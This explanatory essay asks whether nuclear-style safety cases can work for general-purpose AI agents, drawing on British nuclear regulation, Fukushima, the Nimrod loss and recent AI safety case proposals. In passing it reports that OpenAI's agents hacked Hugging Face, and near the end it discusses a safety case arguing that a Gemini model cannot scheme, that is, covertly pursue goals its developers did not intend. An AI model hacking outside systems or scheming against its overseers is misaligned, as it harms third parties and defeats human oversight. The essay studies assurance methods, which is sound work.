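# Can Safety Cases Designed for Nuclear Plants Be Applied to General-Purpose AI Agents?

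## What is a safety case?

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use in a given setting. Engineers write them for nuclear power stations, oil platforms, railways and warships, usually before a major decision such as whether to build a plant or switch a system on. The organisation that builds or runs the system writes the case, an independent assessor checks it for flaws, and a board or regulator then approves or rejects it. Since 2024, AI companies and a British government institute have tried to write safety cases for AI models. This has been awkward, largely because a safety case applies to a given setting and a general-purpose model can be used in many.

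*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) divides a safety case into four parts. ("Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose models of the day.) The scope describes the system and its operating context (who uses it, for what, where, and with which safeguards). The objectives define "safe enough", preferably as a number. The evidence consists of test results, calculations and records, and the arguments explain why that evidence shows that the system meets the objectives. Everyone involved presumes that the system is unsafe until the writer of the safety case persuades them otherwise.

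### A tank in Building 7

Take an invented example. A factory keeps compressed air in a steel tank, one metre across with walls 8 mm thick, in a locked room of its Building 7. The owners want to run it at 10 bar, about ten times the pressure of the air outside, until 2036. If the tank burst it could kill anyone standing beside it. A very small safety case might look like this:

- Claim: in the locked room of Building 7, at up to 10 bar and until 2036, the chance that a burst kills someone is below one in a million per year.
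  - Sub-claim: the wall is strong enough at 10 bar.
    - Evidence: a stress calculation, the steelmaker's certificate, X-rays of the welds.
  - Sub-claim: the wall will still be strong enough in 2036.
    - Evidence: thickness readings from older tanks in the same building, which lose 0.1 mm a year to rust.
  - Sub-claim: a compressor that fails to switch off is very unlikely to kill anyone.
    - Evidence: repair records for the compressor's pressure switch, the maker's tests of the relief valve, the log of who opens the door and when.

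The list leaves out the arguments, which take most of the work. The argument for the wall is a formula: the stress in a thin cylinder is the pressure times the radius, divided by the thickness. Ten bar is 1 megapascal, so the stress is 1 × 500 / 8, or 62.5 megapascals. Ordinary structural steel starts to stretch permanently at around 250 megapascals, about four times that stress. Ten years of rust thins the wall to 7 mm and raises the stress to about 71 megapascals, still well below the limit.

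The compressor needs a different kind of reasoning, which estimates the chance of a death. Suppose the pressure switch sticks once in ten years, the relief valve that should then let the air out jams once in every thousand times it has to open, and someone is in the room for ten minutes a day, or 0.7% of the time. The chance of a death is then 0.1 × 0.001 × 0.007, or about 0.7 in a million per year. This is below the target, even on the pessimistic assumption that every such failure ends in a burst, and leaves a small margin for the risk from bad welds.

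A good assessor would object that the multiplication only works if people's visits have nothing to do with the fault. But the most likely reason for a technician to walk in is that the compressor is making a strange noise. So the factory needs a rule that nobody enters while the pressure alarm is sounding, and evidence that people obey it. The test results were all correct, but the reasoning from them to the claim was flawed, and the assessor could find the flaw only because somebody had written the reasoning down.

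If the same tank were moved into a classroom that pupils use for eight hours a day, someone would be beside it a third of the time instead of 0.7% of the time. The risk would rise 48-fold, to about 33 in a million per year, and the safety case would fail, even though the steel, welds and valve had not changed. Much of the original safety came from a locked door that kept people away from the tank. The scope of a safety case is therefore part of its argument.

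Safety cases can be long, so engineers diagram their structure. In Goal Structuring Notation, each claim is a box called a goal. Lines connect it to the strategy that breaks it into smaller goals and to the context in which it holds, and the lowest goals connect to the evidence. Claims, Arguments, Evidence is a simpler notation with a separate type of box for each of those three elements, and the argument box sits between a claim and whatever supports it.

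*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026), a University of York critique of AI safety cases, describes a published AI example that skips the middle box. The claim that a system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no explanation of why that evidence is enough. In the tank example, this would be like providing the door log without the multiplication.

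### Why Britain moved away from checklists

The older approach to assuring safety is prescriptive regulation, in which a regulator writes technical requirements, such as a minimum wall thickness or inspection frequency, and the operator shows that it has met each one. Under goal-based regulation, the regulator sets only the goal, and the operator must demonstrate that it has met that goal, using whatever method suits the system. This demonstration usually takes the form of a safety case.

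Buhl and colleagues distinguish a safety case from a checklist by the kind of statement each contains. "The design follows the standard" describes a product, and "we tested it with the best available methods" describes a process. The writer of a safety case has to defend a statement about the outcome, that the system is safe enough. The tank in the classroom could pass a checklist covering its wall, valve and certificate, unless the checklist's writer had also thought to cover use in classrooms.

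*Should healthcare providers do safety cases?* (Sujan, Habli and colleagues, 2016), a review of practice in six British industries, reports two complaints about prescriptive regulation. Operators can follow the rules without understanding their own risks, and the rules can hold back industries that depend on new technology.

British industry changed over in stages, often after something had gone badly wrong:

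| Year | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1965 | The nuclear industry becomes the first in Britain with a formal safety case |
| 1976 | An accident at a small chemical factory in Seveso, Italy, leads to legislation on major industrial accidents |
| 1988 | The Piper Alpha oil platform explodes in the North Sea |
| 1990 | Lord Cullen's public inquiry into Piper Alpha reports, and Britain goes on to require safety cases offshore |
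| 1996 | The Ministry of Defence makes safety cases an essential part of buying equipment, in Issue 2 of its Defence Standard 00-56 |
| 1999 | Regulations on major accident hazards require safety cases, or safety reports, from high-risk onshore chemical sites |
| 2005 | A set of safety case regulations for offshore installations comes out |

The 1965 date is from Feakins and colleagues and the rest are from Sujan and colleagues. The nuclear industry adopted safety cases before either of the accidents in the table, so the sequence of accident, inquiry and safety case fits oil and chemicals better than it fits nuclear power. Sujan and colleagues give about as much weight to economic, organisational and technological change as to accidents. Regulators wanted a method flexible enough for industries that had become complicated and fragmented and that kept changing their equipment. That flexibility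 is also much of the method's appeal for AI, where a rulebook might be out of date by the time it was published.

A company that writes a safety case to please its regulator may end up with a longer and more expensive checklist. Cullen wrote in 1990 that a safety case should first assure the operators themselves that they had been systematic about safety, and satisfy the regulator second. In 2009 Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an official review into the loss of a British military aircraft, criticised a "tick-box" approach to safety cases as a contributor to accidents. Buhl and colleagues found little empirical research on whether safety cases prevent accidents. They report that practitioners mostly think the method is effective, though practitioners would have some reason to think so even if it weren't.

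In the older industries, engineers begin the safety case along with the design and keep it up to date until they scrap the system. Feakins and colleagues complain that AI developers tend to start with a finished model and a set of tests that found nothing alarming. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions its engineers made throughout development, and that getting through testing without a crash is only part of the evidence that it is safe.

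### Models, agents and the people who run them

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools to take a series of actions towards a goal, with little step-by-step human direction. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is a useful example because it shows four things that people often group together as "the AI".

The model is a very large file of numbers, produced by training, that a computer uses to turn input text into output text. It cannot act on anything by itself. Ordinary software around the model, which programmers call a scaffold or harness, passes it a request, such as "find out why the login page crashes", and reads the output. If the output contains a command, the software runs it and gives the result back to the model, which then produces the next command. This may repeat dozens of times before the job is finished, with nobody watching each step.

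The tools are whatever those commands can reach, such as a file editor, a terminal, a web browser or a database. Deployment means releasing the model, scaffold and tools together to certain users, or using them for certain tasks, with whatever access they have there. Suppose a student runs the agent on a spare computer to do an exercise, and a small firm runs the same model and scaffold on an engineer's laptop that also holds the password to its live customer records. If the agent runs one wrong delete command, the student loses an afternoon, but the firm might go out of business.

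The developer is the organisation that trains the model, in this case OpenAI. The deployer is the organisation that uses it in a particular setting, in this case the firm. A single company can be both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) distinguishes research, where models run inside sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), from internal deployment, where OpenAI's employees use them for practical work, and external deployment, where everyone else gets access. Running Codex on a customer's computer is external deployment, and at that stage the customer makes many of the important choices.

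Codex is a product for programmers, but it uses a general-purpose model, which can do a wide range of tasks and was not built for any one of them. Its tools are general-purpose too. A terminal that can run a firm's tests can also run a program that sends ten thousand emails.

### The question, and why it became practical

The factory could give a room number as its "given setting", but users will take a general-purpose agent into settings its developer never sees. The question is whether a method that depends so heavily on a known setting can work for such a system.

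Buhl and colleagues think the setting can be broad. In their sketch of a safety case for an AI model, the scope is access for anyone with a free online account, while a second AI system monitors for misuse and alerts staff. The objective is to keep the chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths below one in ten million per year. They offer the sketch as an illustration and don't claim that such a case would be sound. The scope defines who can log in but gives almost no information about what they will do afterwards. The tank's owners knew how many minutes a day someone spent in the room, but the sketch has no equivalent figure for how people will use the model.

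In 2024, the British government's AI Safety Institute, renamed the AI Security Institute the following year, began a research programme on safety cases, described in *Safety cases at AISI*. The institute adopted the Ministry of Defence's definition, including the words "for a given application in a given environment", and acknowledged that nobody could yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than those of the day. Two developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had already included safety cases, or something close to them, in their policies for highly capable models. The institute's *Safety Cases* page lists a template, two sketches and a worked example, dated between December 2024 and June 2025.

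In July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company now wrote "explicit safety cases" before any frontier reinforcement-learning run that it expected to raise capability significantly, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Backs Federal AI Safety Framework As Capabilities Race Ahead*. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training adjusts the model towards whatever scored well.) On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any such run continues. It described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

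David Robinson oversaw the safety reports for twelve of OpenAI's launches. When he left the company, he called for AI laboratories to work more like the nuclear and aviation industries, with layers of redundant safeguards, The Straits Times reported in *Ex-OpenAI engineer says AI needs layers of safety, like nuclear plants*.

OpenAI's September guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning runs, not internal or external deployment, as The Indian Express pointed out in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. A training run is somewhat like the locked room in Building 7, because it happens on computers that OpenAI chooses and can switch off. The guidelines don't cover the engineer's laptop with the customer records on it.

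## What does a nuclear plant's safety case hold fixed?

Nobody in Britain may install or run a nuclear reactor without a licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). The licence covers one site and one operator. Most of its conditions are goal-based, according to ONR's *Technical Inspection Guide (TIG)*. Licence Condition 23 requires the operator to write an adequate safety case for anything it does that may affect safety, and to identify the limits within which the plant must run. Inspectors use a book of principles to judge the result. The newest edition, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), is a draft released for consultation in July, so some of its numbers may change.

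The operator holds the main responsibility for safety and cannot delegate it. Designers, manufacturers and contractors have their own duties, but an operator that pays consultants to write its safety case must still understand the case and answer for it.

Before building anything, the operator studies the site: the ground, flood levels, cooling water supply, any neighboring chemical works, and the schools and hospitals that people might have to evacuate. Analysts use these facts in their calculations. To estimate the radiation dose to someone outside the fence, they need to know where that person is and which way the wind usually blows.

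Engineers fix a plant's design in stages and expand the safety case as they go. ONR's guide *Safety cases* (2026) describes the early version as mostly a statement of intent. Before construction begins, engineers have to show that the detailed design meets its safety objectives. Further versions come before the first tests, before radioactive material arrives, before normal operation and before dismantling. ONR will also assess a reactor design before anyone has chosen a site for it. At each stage the analysts work from a recorded version of the design, because a calculation about one pump may not apply if someone has since ordered a different one.

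### Deciding which faults count

Engineers next list the initiating faults, the events that could start an accident, such as a burst pipe, fire, flood or operator error. ONR expects the list to cover every significant source of radioactivity and every operating state, including shutdown.

No plant could withstand everything on such a list, so engineers choose which faults and external events to design for, and these make up the plant's design basis. They may leave out a fault inside the plant if they expect it to happen less than about once in 100,000 years. They may also leave out faults that would do little harm even if no safety equipment worked. For natural hazards such as floods and earthquakes, they choose a severity that is exceeded only once in 10,000 to 100,000 years and add some margin for uncertainty. Anything they leave out still needs some other argument that the risk is low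 enough.

ONR defines "little harm" by a sliding scale that permits larger doses for rarer faults. Doses are measured in millisieverts (mSv), and people in Britain receive an average of two to three mSv a year, mostly from natural sources.

| Frequency of the fault | Dose limit for a person off site | Dose limit for a person on site |
|---|---|---|
| More than once in 1,000 years | 1 mSv | 20 mSv |
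| Once in 1,000 to 10,000 years | 10 mSv | 200 mSv |
| Once in 10,000 to 100,000 years | 100 mSv | 500 mSv |

Analysts use the scale twice. They first calculate the dose with no safety equipment running, to see whether the fault belongs in the design basis. If it does, they recalculate the dose with the equipment running, to see whether the equipment is good enough.

### One broken pipe, from hazard to evidence

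In a pressurised water reactor, the most common kind, pumps push water through the core at about 150 times atmospheric pressure, which keeps the water liquid at around 300°C. If a pipe breaks, the water escapes and turns to steam, which engineers call a loss-of-coolant accident. The nuclear chain reaction stops quickly, but radioactive decay in the fuel keeps producing heat, at first about 6% of full power. Without fresh water, the metal tubes around the fuel would burst, and eventually the core would melt.

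Suppose a large break happens twice in 10,000 years. Without emergency cooling, someone outside the fence could receive far more than the 10 mSv the scale allows at that frequency, so the fault goes into the design basis.

The analysts then have to assume conditions that would make the accident worse. ONR expects them to start from the least favourable state that the operating rules permit, such as full power. They assume that the worst permitted combination of equipment is out for maintenance and that the worst single failure anywhere in the safety equipment also occurs. They cannot rely on ordinary equipment that might happen to help, and they can rely on a person to do something only if that person would have enough time, clear information and the right training.

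Say the reactor has four emergency pumps, each with its own water, power supply and pipework. One is in pieces on the workshop floor. Another fails to start. A third works perfectly, but it feeds the broken pipe, so its water pours out of the hole. The last one has to cool the core alone. This part of the safety case might look like this:

- Claim: after a break in any cooling pipe, the fuel keeps in its radioactive material.
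  - Sub-claim: one pump delivers enough water to keep the metal tubes below about 1,200°C.
    - Argument: above that temperature the metal reacts rapidly with steam and turns brittle, and the calculation assumes full power and the worst size of break.
    - Evidence: a computer simulation, experiments on a scaled-down rig that check the simulation, flow tests on the real pumps.
  - Sub-claim: at least one pump will be available.
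    - Argument: maintenance, a single failure and the break itself can remove three pumps between them, and there are four.
    - Evidence: drawings that show the pumps share no parts, records of start-up tests, maintenance logs.

The second sub-claim holds only if nobody takes two pumps apart at the same time. The safety case therefore leads to an operating rule that at most one pump may be out for maintenance. If another breaks down, the operator must repair it within a set time or shut the reactor down. The factory's rule about the pressure alarm arose the same way.

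The pumps are one layer of what engineers call defence in depth. Good steel and careful welding make the break unlikely. Leak detectors may catch a crack while there is still time to shut down. If the pumps fail too, a thick containment building holds back much of what escapes from the fuel, and if that leaks, there is an emergency plan for moving people away. ONR wants these layers to be as independent of one another as possible. It prefers a wall to a pump that starts automatically, and an automatic pump to one that somebody has to switch on.

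The analysis so far has been deliberately pessimistic. A second, probabilistic analysis uses realistic estimates to calculate how often things would go wrong overall. Ignoring maintenance, suppose each of the three pumps that can still reach the core fails to start once in a hundred attempts. If their failures are independent, all three fail once in a million breaks. But the pumps came from the same factory, and a bad batch of bearings could stop all of them together. If that happens once in 10,000 breaks, and the chance of a break is 0.0002 per year, the chance of losing all cooling is 0.0002 × 0.0001, or one in 50 million per year. An analyst who forgot about the bearings would get one in five billion, which is a hundred times too low. The analysts repeat this calculation for every fault and add up the results.

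### How safe is safe enough?

ONR compares the totals with two thresholds. Risk above the basic safety level is unacceptable, and the operator can expect close scrutiny from inspectors. If the risk is below the regulatory focus level, ONR puts its effort elsewhere.

| What ONR measures | Basic safety level, per year | Regulatory focus level, per year |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a radiation accident kills a given person, on or off the site | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
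| Chance of accidents at one facility that give someone off site more than 1,000 mSv | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| Chance of accidents at the site that kill 100 people or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million |

The AI safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues uses the same limit as the table's bottom right corner, though for an event ten times as deadly. But a nuclear operator can calculate its figure from site plans, pump tests and weather records.

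ONR used to call these numbers targets. Its consultation document (ONR, 2026) renamed them "risk indicators", partly to stop operators from treating the lower number as a requirement. It also proposes changing some of the numbers. For design-basis faults, the off-site dose at which inspectors stop asking for improvements would rise from 0.01 to 0.1 mSv.

Meeting the numbers doesn't by itself satisfy the law. A 1974 act requires every British employer to reduce risks "so far as is reasonably practicable", a standard engineers usually call ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Since 1949, courts have read "reasonably practicable" to mean that an employer may refuse a safety measure only if its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014), the edition still in force during the consultation, applies the duty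 at every level of risk, including below the lower line.

The tank in Building 7 shows how the test works. Its chance of killing someone was about 0.7 in a million per year, or seven in a million over the ten years to 2036. If preventing a death is worth £2 million, removing all of that risk is worth £14. A second relief valve at £500 would cost about 36 times that, so the owners could reasonably decline to install it. For a reactor that might kill hundreds of people, the same test can justify very expensive equipment.

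In practice, ONR looks first at good practice in engineering and management and only then at the calculation, on the view that operators who follow good practice usually end up with tolerable risk figures. If every similar factory already fitted two valves, the owners would struggle to justify fitting only one by citing the £14 calculation.

### Six things to settle first

Safety cases go out of date, and much of nuclear regulation exists to stop that from happening unnoticed. Several licence conditions govern changes to the plant during and after construction. An engineer who wants to replace a pump must check how the change affects the safety case, and then the operating rules, maintenance schedule and training. ONR warns its inspectors about the cumulative effect of many small modifications that each looked harmless.

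The operator also reviews the whole safety case, normally at least every ten years. It compares the plant with current standards, inspects what has aged, and looks ahead over at least the next decade. If it cannot justify running for that long, it needs a plan to shut down safely. The review also covers the plant's surroundings, since flood levels may change with the climate and a factory may open nearby.

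By the time an operator argues that a reactor is safe enough, then, it has settled six things:

1. The object: one plant, built to a recorded version of a design.
2. The place: one licensed site, with known ground, weather, water and neighbours.
3. The use: a known purpose and a complete list of operating states, from full power to refuelling.
4. The hazards: a list of initiating faults and external events, with a stated cut-off.
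5. The limits: operating rules on things like power, temperature and which equipment has to be working. (The early analysis produces these, and later arguments rely on them.)
6. The responsible party: one licensee, which must control the plant and can shut it down.

All of these change over the sixty years or so that a reactor may run, as steel corrodes and managers retire. They count as fixed because the licensee has to notice each change and then correct the safety argument. To do this, the licensee needs authority over the plant as well as knowledge of it. A licensee that knew about every modification but couldn't forbid any would have trouble keeping its safety case true.

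### The wave at Fukushima

Engineers cannot write down everything that matters to a nuclear plant's safety, even though much about the plant is fixed. The Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan had a fixed site, a known design and a single operator, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, and tsunamis were on its list of hazards. The designers had assumed a wave of 3.1 metres, based on one that crossed the Pacific from Chile in 1960, and the company later raised the figure to about 6 metres. The main buildings stood 10 metres above the sea, and on 11 March 2011 the water reached 14 to 15 metres.

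The reactors had shut down automatically when the earthquake struck, and the emergency diesel generators had started. Then the sea flooded the basements that held most of the generators and electrical switchgear. The three reactors that had been running lost their cooling and melted down. Several layers of protection needed electricity, and a single flood cut off nearly all of it, much as the bad batch of bearings would disable all the pumps.

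The size of the error matters less than how sharply the damage rose past a certain wave height. A wave of 9 metres would have left the main buildings dry, but one a few metres higher could ruin them. ONR calls this a cliff-edge effect, and expects operators to show that a hazard slightly worse than the one they designed for would not disproportionately increase risk. Operators also have to study hazards beyond the design basis, such as the wave that the cut-off excluded.

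In a report on the Fukushima accident later in 2011, Britain's chief nuclear inspector found no significant gaps in the British principles of the time, according to ONR, which revised them anyway. This finding is only partly reassuring, because a principle can require an operator to plan for a sufficiently rare flood, but someone still has to estimate how high that flood would be, often from a few centuries of patchy records. In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's operator, had calculated that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible at the site, and the company had not built defences against it.

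Japan didn't license its reactors on British-style safety cases, so the accident is stronger evidence about the design basis than about the safety case as a method. But a British safety case also depends on a design basis, and a wrong number in it would carry through every later step of the argument, even if the argument were valid.

### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

The next example, Nimrod XV230, did have a safety case, completed the year before the accident. The aircraft was a Royal Air Force patrol plane of a type that had flown for more than thirty years. In September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely escaped and reached a duct that carried very hot air from the engines. The duct was part of the aircraft and the refuelling system was a later addition, but both were in place when the safety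 case was prepared, so the people preparing it could have found the hazard.

Haddon-Cave, who led the official review of the Nimrod accident, concluded that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger and prevented the loss. The people who wrote this one had largely assumed that an aircraft with such a long record was safe anyway. ONR now reprints his criticisms for its own inspectors. Owners outsourced the work to consultants who might never have seen the aircraft. Writers described the aircraft as it was designed and ignored its age. Crews at the Nimrod's base did not know that the original safety case existed, and the only terminal with full access to it was at the manufacturer's site in Chadderton. Haddon-Cave called such documents "self-fulfilling prophesies" because their writers argued that an aircraft was safe when they should have looked for reasons why it might not be.

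All six items on the list were more or less available for the Nimrod, which made a good safety case possible but did not guarantee that anyone would write one.

### Do safety cases invite people to fool themselves?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that asking people to show that a system is safe encourages confirmation bias. They tend to look for evidence that it is safe and explain away the rest. Leveson would rather have engineers try to show that a system is unsafe, as they do in a traditional hazard analysis, which starts from an accident and searches for ways it could happen. Buhl and colleagues count her among several critics who think that safety cases can give false assurance, since an adequate one is very hard to write and review.

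Practitioners have mostly replied that she is describing bad safety cases. Tim Kelly of the University of York, who did much to develop the method, had published a list of seven traps three years earlier, which ONR also reprints. One is the "apologetic" safety case, written to justify accepting a known defect because a redesign would cost too much. Another is a shortage of people skilled at attacking arguments rather than building them. Feakins and colleagues call documents that merely rubber-stamp a decision "paper safety", and say that assessing hazards systematically should keep a safety case from becoming one. They give the same answer to Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who has objected that safety cases harm people's reasoning and argued that AI developers should concentrate on gathering evidence.

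This reply is fair, but it could excuse almost any failure. The people who write safety cases usually have a schedule, a budget and an employer who wants them to conclude that the system is safe. If the method works only for people who can ignore these pressures, its critics have a point.

Nuclear practice handles this better by requiring analysts to assume that equipment will fail. In the broken-pipe analysis, the rules required the analyst to assume that one pump had failed. Such rules build much of Leveson's preferred method into the safety case. However, they only help with faults that someone has already listed, and the Nimrod safety case went wrong during hazard assessment.

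Haddon-Cave wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases" so that authors would start from the danger. According to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

Accident statistics are unlikely to settle whether safety cases work. Buhl and colleagues point out that the nature of the risk makes evidence on effectiveness hard to produce. If ten reactors each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per year of a terrible accident, together they would average one every 10,000 years. If a worse method of assurance made them ten times as dangerous, they would average one every 1,000 years. In either case, fifty years would probably pass without an accident, so an observer could infer almost nothing from that record about which method the operators had used.

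The views of the industry's own overseers on the paperwork are weaker evidence. The UK government's *Overhaul of nuclear system to speed up building and cut costs* reports that a taskforce led by the economist John Fingleton found British nuclear regulation "overly complex" and "bureaucratic", with a preference for process over safe outcomes. The government wanted to build power stations faster and more cheaply, so it had its own reasons to welcome that verdict. But ONR accepted much of the criticism of safety cases. Some sixty years after the first nuclear safety cases, ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced that the regulator had merged two of its guides into one, to help operators return their safety cases to documents that staff use to run the plant.

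## What would a safety case for an AI agent be about?

A nuclear safety case is about a specific plant, but a safety case for an AI agent could be about language models in general, one trained model, that model as its developer offers it to the public, or one company's use of it. The choice affects which claims the safety case can support and who could write it.

A hypothetical AI agent answers customers' messages for an online pharmacy. It can look up orders and reschedule deliveries, and it passes questions about doses to a pharmacist. The pharmacy rents the agent's model from a developer that also rents it to thousands of other businesses and to the public.

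### Fission and power stations

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (Clymer et al., 2024) proposed a structure for such arguments. In the online discussion of the report, a commenter who had done research in the field said that engineers have only ever written safety cases for particular uses of a technology, not for the technology itself. A customer-service bot is a use of a language model, just as a power station is a use of nuclear fission.

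Clymer had pointed to ONR's principles for judging nuclear safety cases and said that nothing similar existed for advanced AI agents. This didn't surprise the commenter, who argued that engineers write a safety case to address the hazards of a particular system. Different AI systems have different hazards, so nobody could list the requirements for all of them in advance. The commenter added that plenty of standards already existed for narrower uses of AI, including one for self-driving vehicles.

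Clymer accepted the distinction. He also conceded much of the commenter's complaint that his report neglected earlier safety cases for drones and self-driving cars, explaining that he had been thinking mostly about kinds of system that were a year old or didn't exist yet. But Clymer had a point about ONR's principles, which apply to all British nuclear facilities, while each operator writes its own safety case. Someone could sensibly write principles for judging agents' safety cases, even if a single safety case for agents in general makes no sense.

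A safety case for nuclear fission in general doesn't make much sense. Some facts about fission hold in every reactor, for example that the fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. But nobody can calculate the radiation dose to a neighbour without knowing which plant is involved and where the neighbour lives.

Clymer and colleagues define a safety case as an argument that, if an "AI macrosystem" is deployed in a specific setting for a stated period, the chance of a catastrophe in that period is below a threshold such as 0.1%. The macrosystem includes the models, the ordinary software around them and the people who help to run it. Their example is OpenAI's millions of running copies of GPT-4, its leading model at the time, together with the contractors who review suspicious outputs and the procedures for restricting the service. This macrosystem is in use, but its use is whatever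 OpenAI's customers do with it, which is much less definite than generating electricity on one site.

Dobbe (2025) makes a harsher version of the objection in *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms*, a reply to an international report on AI safety by 96 experts. He draws heavily on Leveson to argue that safety belongs to a whole system, including its operators and the organisation around them, and that engineers can design it into such a system but never into a model alone. He concludes that "Safe General-Purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

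If the pharmacy's agent moves a delivery to the wrong day, the harm depends on facts outside the model: whether the parcel held insulin or shampoo, how much the customer had left, and whether a pharmacist looks over the changes.

Even so, a claim about a component can support an argument about the whole. The maker of the relief valve in Building 7 tested it without knowing which factory would buy it, and the results still served as evidence in the tank's safety case. They showed how often the valve would jam, and the factory's owners worked out what that meant for people in the room. An AI developer could supply facts about a model in the same way. But a relief valve has one job, whereas the developer has to guess which facts each customer will need.

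### What a reactor has and an agent lacks

Lee, Zhu and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related methods for *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026). They write that safety cases in aviation and nuclear engineering rely on well-specified boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which modern AI systems lack. Developers discover what a model can do only after training it, and its behavior then depends on the prompt (the text it receives) and the tools around it.

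The table compares their points with the conditions at a nuclear plant. The last column, added here, classifies each difference as one of degree if nuclear engineers face a milder form of the same problem, or one of kind if they face no real equivalent.

| | Nuclear plant | AI agent | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | A fence, and drawings of everything inside it | Whatever the connected tools can reach | Degree |
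| Design | Engineers change a few parts at a time and record each change | New training, data or tools can alter behaviour throughout | Degree |
| Control of changes | The licensee must approve each one | The developer may update the model without asking the deployer | Kind |
| Failure modes | A long list from decades of analysis, with some gaps | A shorter list that testers and users keep adding to | Degree |
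| Capabilities | Engineers specify them before building | Developers discover them after training | Kind |
| Dependence on setting | The dose depends on the weather and the neighbours | Behaviour depends on prompts, tools and documents | Degree |

The danger from physical equipment also depends on its setting. The tank in Building 7 would have been 48 times as dangerous in a classroom. But moving a tank requires a crane, while someone can give an agent a different job in one sentence. Safety cases for physical systems can also miss failure modes, as the Nimrod's did before the crash that killed its crew.

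The capabilities row is different because a general-purpose model, unlike a cooling pump, can turn out months after it enters service to have abilities unrelated to its job. If the pharmacy's model turns out to be good at breaking into computers, the pharmacy has acquired a hazard that nobody designed and that is unrelated to deliveries. The difference in control of changes is easier to remove. A contract that fixed the version of the model would remove most of it, although the pharmacy would also have to do without the developer's repairs.

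Lee and colleagues sometimes overstate the contrast between older safety cases and those for AI agents. They describe the older cases as depending on predictability, with the same inputs producing the same outputs, but the broken-pipe analysis allowed for pumps that fail to start once in a hundred attempts. Elsewhere they accept that traditional safety cases already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change, and say the difference lies in where and when the uncertainty arises. Reactor engineers can resolve much of it during design, whereas AI developers encounter much of it after training and their customers encounter more once the agent is in use.

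AI developers often have no agreed standard to measure an agent against. Reactor fuel, by contrast, has to stay below a known temperature. Many of an agent's tasks have no agreed right answer, so evaluators compare the agent with the people or software that did the job before, even though nobody had formally certified them. The claim "The agent moves deliveries no worse than the old call centre did" is useful if the call centre was safe.

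*Accountable partial understanding* (2026) reduces the problem to three assumptions behind older assurance cases (the broader family that includes safety cases): a fairly stable system, a fairly stable body of evidence, and people who manage the changes. But AI tools may now select, summarise or even produce the evidence, so the pharmacist who wants to know how the agent behaved last month might read a summary that another model wrote. The paper still counts assurance cases among the most important tools for agents, provided they also track how much authority people have delegated to the agent and which events would invalidate the argument.

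### Can the setting be "anyone with an account"?

Buhl and colleagues don't think a safety case has to name a particular use. They expect that the operating context for frontier AI will often be widespread deployment, with many people using the model for open-ended tasks. The writer must instead specify who can access the model and how, which safeguards are in place, and when the argument stops applying.

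Account holders in the sketch use the model through an API, which lets them send requests without receiving a copy of the model. The developer can therefore watch for misuse and cut off accounts, which it could not do if it had published the model file.

The sketch also has an expiry condition. It allows for a year of expected improvement from better prompts and scaffolds, and for the gains from further training equal to a tenth or more of the original computation. Once these allowances are used up, the developer must write a new safety case. This resembles the tank's allowance for rust, except that the factory had measured its rate of rust, and nobody has a similarly steady rate for how much the results people get from a model will improve next year.

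A developer can also declare some uses out of scope. Buhl and colleagues give medical diagnosis as an example, and note that the safety case may then have to explain how the developer will prevent that use. Suppose a customer tells the pharmacy's agent that her parcel is late and asks if she can safely skip tonight's tablet. The developer's terms forbid medical advice, but she has never seen them, and the model can easily produce an answer. The terms would need backing as solid as the tank's locked door, such as software that detects the question and sends it to the pharmacist.

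Buhl and colleagues call it "virtually impossible" to assess every risk scenario individually for systems this general, and accept that developers may have to fall back on safety cases for specific applications. They see this as a loss, because wide use benefits society as well as the developer.

Their position is sound for some claims. A bridge designer doesn't need to know where lorries are going if none may weigh more than 40 tonnes. Similarly, a safety case can leave the setting open-ended if some such limit holds whatever people do. Access terms alone are more like a rule about who may drive on to the bridge. The developer still needs an equivalent of the weight limit, perhaps an action that the model can't perform or that its tools block.

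Writers can also leave the terms vague without noticing. In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked the ability to cause severe harm by scheming (covertly pursuing goals that its developers did not intend). Six outside reviewers each spent about a day a week on it for three months. In *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026), they praise the safety case as unusually explicit about its reasoning, but they could not tell exactly what it was about.

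Google DeepMind did not specify in its safety case whether "the AI model" meant the language model alone or the model with its scaffold, memory, tools and safeguards. It also did not specify whether "internal deployment" meant deployment to some of the company's AI researchers or to the whole of Google, with about 185,000 employees and products such as Search, Gmail and Android. Nor did it define severe harm, so the reviewers had to supply a definition, which included losses above $1 billion or 100 to 1,000 deaths in a single incident.

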